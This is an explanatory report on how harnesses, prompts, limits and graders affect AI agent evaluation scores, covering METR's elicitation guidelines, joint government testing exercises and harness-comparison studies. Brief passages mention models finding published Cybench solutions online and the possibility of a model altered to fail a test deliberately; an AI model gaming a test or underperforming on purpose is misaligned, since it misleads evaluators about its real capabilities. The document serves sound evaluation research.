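# Who should adapt an AI model to an unfamiliar evaluation: the developer, the evaluator or the model itself

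## What adapting a model to a test involves

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model tasks and scores its output to measure what the model can do. Early evaluations of language models mostly consisted of single questions. Many evaluations now test models as agents, which work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies and governments use evaluations to compare models and to learn whether a model could seriously help with acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or carry them out itself. Tests for the second purpose are called dangerous-capability evaluations.

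A language model by itself only takes in material and produces text. In an agent evaluation, other software has to pass it the task, run the commands it writes, keep the conversation to a manageable length and end the run. This software is the harness, which many authors call a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness together. It divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the loop that drives it, the actions open to it, stored state, and checks on its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Anthropic uses a separate term, evaluation harness, for the software that hands out tasks, records runs and grades them. A fault in either harness can lower a model's score.

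Adapting a model to a test means connecting the tools, choosing the message format, writing the prompts, setting the limits and reading the answers so that the model and the test work together. The developer or the evaluator can do this, and a capable model can do part of it by reading error messages and correcting its own output. Adaptation overlaps with elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, better harnesses or extra training. A model is under-elicited when it scores below what it could reach with reasonable effort. The shortfall can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cites research that found gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

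### One task, from instructions to score

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, is a convenient example because the UK AI Security Institute, which develops it with Meridian Labs, documents each step. The sample task in *ReAct Agent*, the institute's guide to Inspect's standard agent, is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a common exercise in computer security. The model gets a Linux machine, a command line and a text editor, and has three attempts to find a "flag", a string in a known format.

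An evaluator usually reaches a model through an online service that the model's developer or a hosting company runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that faults in these services caused more errors in its own evaluations than anything else, and that new models were affected most. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses. In one case, the setting for how much to reason never reached OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The evaluator's own software can also be at fault. The UK AI Security Institute's fixes to Inspect, its evaluation software, include one for streamed responses that failed with newer versions of OpenAI's Python library. The model can't fix any of these faults. The developer knows the right settings, and an evaluator can at least detect a problem by trying a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's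 published scores.

The instructions come next. Inspect combines the evaluator's description of the puzzle with default text that tells the model it has tools, should reason before acting, and must call a tool named "submit" when it has an answer. Faults mentioned by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, include harness code that accidentally cuts off the end of the task and prompts that describe the tools incorrectly. Anthropic reports a subtler fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The instructions for one task called for a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the grading software checked only one location. Only the evaluator can fix faults like these, although a model may get past some by guessing. Even when the instructions are sound, a model may have habits that don't suit the test, such as waiting for a human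 to confirm each step. An extra sentence in the prompt may correct this, or the developer can train the model out of it.

Along with the instructions, the model receives a description of each tool. *Custom Tools* explains that in Inspect, every tool must have a description, and every input must have a stated type and purpose. The model relies on these descriptions because it never sees the tools' code. If two tools have similar descriptions, the model may pick the wrong one, and the evaluator can reword the descriptions without changing the tools. A developer can help earlier by training the model on many kinds of tools or by telling evaluators which kinds it already handles well.

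Suppose the model now wants a list of the files on the machine. It cannot run the command itself. It writes a structured request that names the command-line tool and gives the command, and the harness reads the request, runs the command and sends back the output. The content of a request can be wrong even when its form is right. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, gives the example of a model that chose the correct database tool but asked for a field called "revenue" when the database had "Revenue_USD". A model that gets a clear error message back can correct this on its next try.

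A request in an unfamiliar format is harder to recover from, because the harness may not recognise it as a request. Models write tool calls in many ways, so *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses a tolerant parser, the software that extracts the tool call from the model's text. It accepts Python-style calls, several tag formats, and data objects that give the tool's name under any of six labels. If every variant fails, the parser records an empty list, and the run counts toward the errors for omitted tool calls. The results then do not distinguish a model that requested the right tool in an unanticipated format from one that made no request. *ToolFailBench* (2026) sorts failures by cause, which overall scores do not show, but its "Tool-Skip" label still covers every response without a valid executed call. The evaluator can add the missing format to the parser, and the developer can supply a parser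 or publish the format. The model can adjust only if the harness reports back to it that the call did not go through.

Sometimes a model writes that it will call a tool and then does not call it. Some harnesses end the run when a message contains no tool call. Inspect's standard agent instead sends the model a reminder to continue or submit, which adds almost no overhead and keeps these runs from ending early.

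When a tool fails, the harness determines whether the model is told. Inspect reports expected errors to the model, such as a command that takes too long or a file that the model has no permission to read, so that the model can try something else. The model is responsible for what it does next. *MCP-Atlas* describes an agent that repeated the same call five times without backing off or trying another server. Inspect does not report unexpected errors, such as a lost network connection, to the model, and marks the whole attempt as an error. The evaluator can have such attempts rerun automatically, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain kinds of task, rerunning gives those tasks extra chances to succeed, so evaluators should check whether the retried attempts score differently from the rest. Refusals raise a similar problem, particularly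 with hacking puzzles. Inspect can repeat a request that a content filter blocked, and a developer may be able to provide access without the filter.

Every run also has limits. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Inspect's agent stops by default when the conversation fills that space, unless the evaluator has switched on a method for shortening it. The evaluator may also set limits on time, messages, cost or tokens (the amount of text the model may process in one attempt). The sample values in the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* include 15 minutes, 30 messages and about 500,000 tokens. An attempt that hits a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", so limits that suit one model can penalise another that reasons at greater length. A plain time limit also penalises a model whose hosting service is busy, though Inspect has a second kind that excludes most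 of the waiting. A model can pace itself only if the harness shows it how much of the budget remains.

Finally, the model calls the submit tool with its answer. In the sample puzzle, the model gets three attempts at the flag, and an evaluator who allowed only one would be running a harder test. Some models write that they are submitting but never call the tool, which the same reminder usually corrects.

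Scoring the flag is easy because the software only checks whether the submitted text contains it. Other tests require the answer in a set format. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, an answer that does not follow the requested format counts as incorrect. If a second model acts as grader and the software cannot read its verdict, Inspect leaves the attempt out of the score. The policy is reasonable where following instructions is part of the job, but when a model has not seen the format before, it counts an adaptation problem as a lack of ability. Inspect records the reason for the mark, so an evaluator can find these cases afterwards. Graders can also reject correct answers. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce scientific results, one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on that test rose from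 42% to 95% after a researcher fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

### METR's guidelines of March 2024

An evaluator who reads through the failed runs will find faults like these mixed in with tasks that the model could not do. In March 2024, METR proposed a way to separate the two in its guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities, which it released with a collection of resources labelled version 0.1. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or tested whether its categories of failure form natural groups.

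The guidelines aim for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which may be more than it does as delivered. METR gives three reasons for this. Someone may modify the model after theft or release, or from inside the laboratory. Among many users, some will find better prompts and tools than the evaluator did. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer altered the model to make it fail the test.

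The first step is basic elicitation, in which the evaluator trains the model at least a little in following instructions and using tools, and gives it the best harness available. At a minimum, the harness lets the model reason in steps, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context. The evaluator then uses a development set of tasks to find and fix problems, and a separate test set for the final score. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, described this approach as closer to a protocol than to an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set.

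METR divides the remaining failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easily fixed cause unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and the fix works for nearly all tasks. Examples include harness bugs, refusals and failures to follow simple formatting. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in a long run. A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix that would hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step and runs out of tokens would do better on this task by checking less, but might then make careless mistakes on another.

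| Kind of failure | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or work around every one | Fix and rerun, repair the run and continue from that point, or count it as a success |
| Real | Make an honest attempt to remove it by training or a better harness | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Fix at least the most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave what remains as failures, or repair them if the evaluator chose to treat them as spurious |

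The evaluator repeats the development stage until no spurious failures remain. Some other failures can remain, and if new kinds keep appearing, the evaluator may stop after dealing with the five most important causes.

The difficulty is deciding which failures are spurious. METR suggests a test for failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person without special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct them, and they should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. Formatting errors usually meet both criteria, so a wrongly formatted answer calls for repair under METR's guidelines, whereas Inspect's scorer marks it as incorrect. An evaluator can follow both only by reviewing the failed runs before reporting the score.

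Since this leaves room for judgement, METR adds some checks. Rerunning or excluding attempts should never be used to lower the total, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. A third party can read the records of the test runs and confirm that every remaining failure has an explanation. The evaluator should also test the whole procedure on a well-known model and see whether the result is plausible.

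At the end, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they do not expect another team to do significantly better on the test set, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR limits the first claim in a footnote. The evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain, and need not rule out that a team could find one within a week by trying a hundred strategies. The declaration therefore depends heavily on what the evaluators know. If a developer has trained its model on a particular tool format and not told them, they can sign in good faith and still be badly wrong. METR would ideally have a second team try to beat the score afterwards.

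METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete this elicitation within a month, and acknowledged that finding and correcting failures at test time takes a lot of labour. It also expected errors in both directions, with the result too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if the evaluators classify real failures as spurious.

Later official guidance also separates tuning from testing. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators keep three separate sets of items. It recommends two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The document does not formally cover agent evaluations, but the network considers many of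 its practices applicable to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also covers agents in a draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened to public comment until March 2026.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a test has 100 tasks, of which model A can solve 60 and model B can solve 66. Both models run in the same harness. Its tool format is familiar to A but new to B, and the harness breaks 10% of A's runs and 25% of B's. A run is equally likely to break whether or not the model can solve the task.

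| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can solve | 60 | 66 |
| Share of runs that the harness breaks | 10% | 25% |
| Score if broken runs count as failures | 60 × 0.90 = 54 | 66 × 0.75 = 49.5 |
| Score if the evaluator leaves broken runs out | 54 of 90 = 60% | 49.5 of 75 = 66% |
| Score if broken runs count as successes | 54 + 10 = 64 | 49.5 + 25 = 74.5 |

If broken runs count as failures, the weaker model scores 4.5 points higher. The order reverses once the harness breaks more than about 18% of B's runs, since 82% of 66 is roughly 54.

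Leaving out the broken runs gives the right answer here only because runs break at random. In practice, long tasks are more likely to overflow a model's context or hit a limit, so leaving out broken runs would remove many of the hardest tasks and raise both scores.

METR permits counting broken runs as successes when the failures are spurious. This overstates both models' scores, because some of those runs would have failed anyway. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the error is on the cautious side, but it makes the comparison between the models misleading by widening a true gap of 6 points to 10.5. Repairing the harness and rerunning the tasks would take more work, but it would bring the expected scores to 60 and 66.

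### Best performance or like conditions

How much of this repair work an evaluator should do depends on the purpose of the test. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure how much a model could do with good support, because a capable attacker would not give up over a formatting error. Suppose that in the invented example a developer must add safeguards once its model can solve 55 tasks. Both models can, but counting broken runs as failures puts both scores below 55. Because the decision about safeguards depends on each model's own score rather than the ranking, the evaluator should adapt the harness to each model as far as time allows.

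"Good support" still needs a definition. The UK AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. Results from a harness that took specialists months to build may be weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve with the same model, and results from a bare command line may be weak evidence of what a well-funded group could achieve.

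Two models' scores are comparable if the models were tested under similar conditions, so that a difference between the scores reflects the models and not the way someone tested them. Epoch AI considers one standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code for assessing the frontier of capability. It says that fitting the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and may lead the evaluator to tune to the particular test.

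The International Network resolves part of this by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator judges them. The judging should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The network also notes that elicitation need not always seek the upper limit of a model's capabilities. A test of a customer-service model, for example, should resemble the conditions in which customers will use it.

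Even for a comparison, the meaning of "like conditions" is not obvious. Models A and B ran in the same harness, with the same instructions and parser, and this ranked them in the wrong order. An evaluator could instead give each model the same number of working days and the same tuning tasks, and let the resulting harnesses differ. That would be fairer to a model with an unusual format, but it would make the scores depend on the skill of the people doing the adapting. Other laboratories could check the comparison only if the evaluator recorded each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

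## Three government institutes test the same model and get different scores

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore kept records of this kind while testing the same model, and used them to trace why their scores differed. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The exercise was a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since been renamed and whose guidance on tuning and testing appears above. Llama 3.1 is now old and the tests were easy even for 2024, but later exercises built on what the institutes learned about method.

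### The 2024 pilot

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Singapore's score was still more than six points lower than the US score. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted answers and to the token limits on the model's reasoning, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After the institutes aligned both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

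| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the apparent mathematical errors came from the test set-up. These were what METR calls spurious failures. The model could not have corrected them, because on a single-question test the run ends before anyone reads the answer.

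The second test, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. The pilot used it to see how often the model would make up an answer in those cases. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that match the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference is "eight days" and the model writes "about eight days", precision is two thirds, recall is 1, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.8. A correct answer can lose marks for an extra word, and instructions about the form of the answer can raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

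Here the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions, while the US had the model reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's.

The GSM8K gap was a fault because the institutes had meant to measure the same thing in the same way, and Singapore's software interfered with the measurement. Once they found the cause, nobody had a reason to defend the lower score. On SQuAD 2.0, each score correctly describes how the model did with a particular prompt, so neither needed fixing. Which score to use depends on the purpose of the test: 82.7 is a better measure of what the model can do, and 73.3 may be a better guide to how it will serve people who write short, plain prompts. Either kind of prompt could be used to compare models, but it would be misleading to compare one model's score on one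 kind with another model's score on the other.

The US changed the reasoning and the instructions together, so the pilot cannot show which change helped. The network responded by reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies. It also discussed having institutes register their methods before a test, which would have revealed the differences on GSM8K earlier.

The US alone ran a third test, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Some of the gap may have come from the prompts, because the worked examples were all in English. The network suggested writing them in each language in future.

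### The 2025 agent exercise

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second joint exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised it in *International joint testing exercise* (July 2025), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave the full account in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The participants wanted to learn how test settings affect scores, and they did not name the models.

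Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Adaptation now included translating the tools, which introduced new faults. In the Telugu version, for example, both the tasks and the tools had people's names in Telugu script, but the models sometimes converted them back to English spelling, and the tools then found no match. In the Telugu tasks on sensitive information, technical failures accounted for about 14% of one model's results and 18% of the other's, compared with 1.3% and 11.6% in English. These failures make safety harder to judge, because an agent that cannot operate its tools may leave a harmful task undone without having refused it.

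The UK led the other half, on hacking. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on capture-the-flag puzzles from two collections. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79, which both models solved much more often. Earlier Cybench results were hard to compare. *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, allowed one attempt of 15 steps on its standard runs, and it warns against comparing its results directly with those of a US and UK test in which the best model averaged 26.5%.

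This time the institutes agreed on a baseline first. Each model got ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and access to a command line and Python. The temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in choosing each token, was 0.7. UK AISI also suggested code to translate the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

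| Change from the baseline | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Temperature between 0.55 and 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score was about 39% lower at the top of the range than at the bottom; Model F changed little |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Extra reasoning instructions, or a worked example | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to about 62–63%, and F from 56.5% to 51–56%; no significant effect across all the data |
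| Python or command-line tool removed | Small declines; no significant effect across all the data |

Temperature was the only one of these settings with a clear effect in the combined statistical analysis, and only for Model E. (The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary swap the labels of Models E and F, but the detailed results point to E.) This may be due to the models' other settings rather than the models themselves. F's settings restricted each choice to the 64 most likely tokens and cut off the least likely of those, while E's had no such restriction, so the same temperature allowed E more randomness. Using one temperature for every model therefore doesn't necessarily test them under similar conditions, and Seah and colleagues recommend trying several values on a few tasks for each model before the full test.

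The extra tokens made little difference for a different reason. Model E used much of its token budget repeating itself. It reached the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but did hardly better with twice the budget. Model F usually stopped well short of the limit. The harness had a tool for giving up, and F abandoned about 40% of its failed baseline runs. None of the variations removed that tool or told the model to keep going. Under METR's guidelines, such a consistent habit of giving up would be a candidate for repair.

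When the institutes removed a tool, the models did some of the adapting themselves. Python was still installed on the machine, so a model without the Python tool could run Python from the command line, and a model without the command-line tools could run commands from inside a Python script. The models found these routes even though their instructions still listed the missing tool. Without the Python tool, however, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F.

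#### Faults in the machines

The more serious problem was unplanned variation in the virtual machines. Each attempt ran on one of these simulated computers, which keep the agent away from real systems. A keyword search of the Intercode records found signs of machine trouble, such as missing files, unavailable services and timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

Task 7 required a file from the internet. Both models failed it all ten times, and in the attempt that Seah and colleagues examined, the machine could not find the web address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. The instructions for Task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and the researchers found that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A scan by a language model flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the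 agents usually failed, and in very few of the others. Some of the tasks they usually failed may have been hard only because the machine had no working connection.

These faults could change the ranking of the two models. If every failed attempt with signs of a machine fault had succeeded, E's Intercode score would rise from 67.5% to about 72%, and F's from 56.5% to about 74%. These are rough upper bounds, because the starting scores come from runs at a higher temperature than the ones searched for faults, the keyword search also picks up timeouts that the model caused by choosing a slow calculation, and some affected tasks had other solutions. But E's lead of 11 points is too uncertain to treat as a difference in ability until someone repairs the machines and reruns the tasks.

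Giving a model internet access can instead make its score too high. NIST reviewed transcripts and found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had solved some Cybench puzzles by finding published solutions online. Evaluators have to supply the files a task needs without also supplying the answer, and they can't tell from the score alone whether they made either mistake.

#### Larger budgets for later models

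The finding about token limits has not carried over to stronger models, and UK AISI had warned in 2025 that it might not. In its later tests, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks required budgets above 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

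The institute still uses the 2.5-million limit to measure trends on its narrower tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it does so to keep results comparable, and because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle.

### What sharing can repair

Shared code and transcripts helped most where a record showed that something had gone wrong. They exposed the wrong file name, the broken connection and the fault in Singapore's parser, and in each case an evaluator could make a repair that others could check. This requires more than the scores, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now advises keeping full logs, the model version, the hosting provider, the exact version of the code and all settings. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains how to search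 such logs and uses Cybench runs to show how an evaluator can check that a test worked as intended.

Such openness was easy in the pilot because the model and questions were public. Dangerous-capability evaluations are harder to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from the Canadian institute to publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold details such as sensitive cyber data sets. Outsiders could then understand the test but could not check the records for misread answers.

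Even if the institutes shared everything, they could still agree on a score that is too low. If all three had used the UK's prompt on SQuAD 2.0, they would probably have agreed on a score near 73, with no sign that a more careful prompt could add nine points. There is also no reason to think that 82.7 was the most the model could reach. Agreement shows that the institutes applied a method consistently, but someone has to try a different method to find out whether the first one brings out the model's ability.

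The agent exercise covered only two new prompts and two missing tools, always with the same basic agent and with wide margins of error. A fault in the code that translated tool calls would have affected every institute that used it, and a fourth institute running the same code would most likely get the same scores. Two details in the records are consistent with such a fault. Model F called tools that did not exist in 33% of its attempts, and the usual name was "unknown", which could be a placeholder that software inserts when it cannot read a request. In one run, Model E wrote twice that the system was not responding to its tool calls, each time following this with a neatly written request to give up. Seah and colleagues treat the first as invented tools and the second as stalled reasoning, and they may be right. The developers of the two models could check, because they know which tool-call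 format each one learned in training.

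## The same model under different harnesses

The institutes in the 2025 exercise all used the same basic agent, so their results could not show how much a score depends on harness design. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this with five models and three harnesses. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that usually require searching the web, reading files or running code. Starace used its two easier levels, with 53 and 86 questions, and gave every combination of model and harness three attempts at each question. Starace pre-registered the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

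### Three designs on GAIA

In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Inspect's standard agent uses this design. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of steps, the actor carries them out with the tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends the task back for a revised plan. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a detailed plan without using tools, then starts afresh with the plan and works through to an answer without a rater checking it.

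The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder level. The figures in brackets exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
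| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's main result is that Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct, but this depends on leaving out the crashed runs. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's Python library did not recognise. The fault affected 314 runs, all using Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Counting these runs as failures halves the gain to 14 points, and counting them all as successes would raise it to about 31. Starace treats 28 as the corrected figure. It is probably a little high, because leaving out the crashed runs probably removes some of the harder questions. The error appeared after the harness had removed earlier web results from the conversation to save space, which happens in long runs.

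The tools also differed. ReAct kept the web browser from Inspect's version of the test, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the Claude models' gains may come from the tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. On the harder level, moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku 4.5's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11, with no clear effect on the other three models. On the easier level, Haiku lost 23 points, even with the crashed runs counted as failures. This is better evidence of a large harness effect than the 28-point difference for Opus.

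Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier level, this was true of the three Claude models. Excluding crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One possible reason for the difference between levels is that Opus answered more than 80% of the easier questions in every harness and had little room to improve. Starace considers it equally possible that a good harness matters more for a strong model when the task is hard enough.

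The ReAct runs on the harder level made 22 tool calls on average, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning harnesses. Among runs with at least one tool error, 38% ended with a correct answer under ReAct, compared with 57% under planner-actor-rater and 51% under planner-then-executor. The data do not show why. Starace had left the models' reasoning modes off to save money, and writing a plan may have partly made up for this, so planning could help less with reasoning on.

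### Similar scores, very different token use

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work such as fixing bugs and building software. Each pairing of model and harness had one attempt at each task, with a 15-minute limit.

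| Harness | Qwen, tasks solved | MiniMax, tasks solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference between harnesses running the same model was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18. Each task is worth 2 points, and Vats and Golev's breakdown of failures lists up to two fewer solved tasks per combination of model and harness than their pass rates imply, a discrepancy of up to 4 points. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank the harnesses by accuracy, but they don't show that the harnesses are equally good either.

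The harnesses also differed in ways that their similar averages didn't show. When a model got stuck in Goose, the run usually ended without a solution. Runs in OpenHands more often ended with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and runs in OpenCode more often ran out of time. On tasks that called for a new program, the models solved 69% in OpenHands and 38% in each of the others, but there were only eight such tasks.

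OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although its runs took only slightly more turns. Vats and Golev attribute the gap to the amount of text in each turn and to differences in how the harnesses count tokens. They consider the ratio robust, but the counting may matter more than they suggest, because Goose's figures work out at about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. That is very little if each request includes the instructions and the conversation so far.

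Even if the true ratio is much smaller, harnesses that score alike under a generous token budget could score far apart under a strict one. OpenCode averaged roughly 570,000 tokens per attempt with Qwen, more than the 500,000 in Inspect's sample settings.

### Specialised and general-purpose harnesses

Comparisons between a standard harness and one built for a particular model or test have shown larger gaps in accuracy. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, so the gain from Claude Code was about twice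 the spread between models. This was not a controlled experiment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different teams built the public harnesses, which differ in too many ways to show which part caused the gain.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 twice on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of tasks. Their minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls, shorten the conversation or check the model's work. An improved version added retries and shortened the conversation, and a full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. All three models scored higher with each version. GLM gained 13 points between the minimal harness and the full one, and the other two gained 8.5 each.

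Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared harnesses designed for one benchmark with their own general-purpose harness. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. Zhang and colleagues cite very large gaps from the project's leaderboard on the software repairs, including 68% against 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% against 12% for GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues do not cover Sonnet 4.5, so at least that comparison comes from later leaderboard data.

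A gap of 34 points probably reflects a poor fit between the general-purpose harness and the models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who reanalysed the leaderboard's data, explain that this harness makes the model write Python code for every action, even searching the internet. That may be unfamiliar to a model trained to request tools in another way. Kapoor and colleagues also searched the records of three benchmarks and found that about 40% of failed runs hit an obstacle, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or unavailable software. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but METR would count those that did as spurious if an evaluator could easily remove them.

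The benefit of a specialised harness also varies by test. Gundlach and colleagues found that on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialised harness made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. They caution that their results depend on the general-purpose harness they used as the baseline, since a weak baseline makes any alternative look good.

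### How well a model fits a harness

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. It also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Each model had one counted run per task. The table shows Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra in points, with a minus sign where GPT was ahead.

| Harness | TUA-Bench (120 tasks) | ALE-CLI (99 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks) |
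|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +4.2 | −0.7 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | −1.0 | −5.4 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | −5.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| PI | −7.2 | −8.2 | −30.2 |

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. PI is a sparse harness with four tools and no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs across two of the task sets, the model's last command never finished, and the model waited for output until the run ended. GPT avoided much of this problem by setting its own time limit on more than half of its commands.

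Li and colleagues describe a task on which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the same mistake in two harnesses. It started an image editor without including a command to quit, so the editor waited indefinitely for more input. In PI, Kimi received no information about the problem and failed when it reached the 40-minute limit. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and notified the model of the timeout. Kimi then worked out its mistake, checked the image and finished the task in 11 minutes overall.

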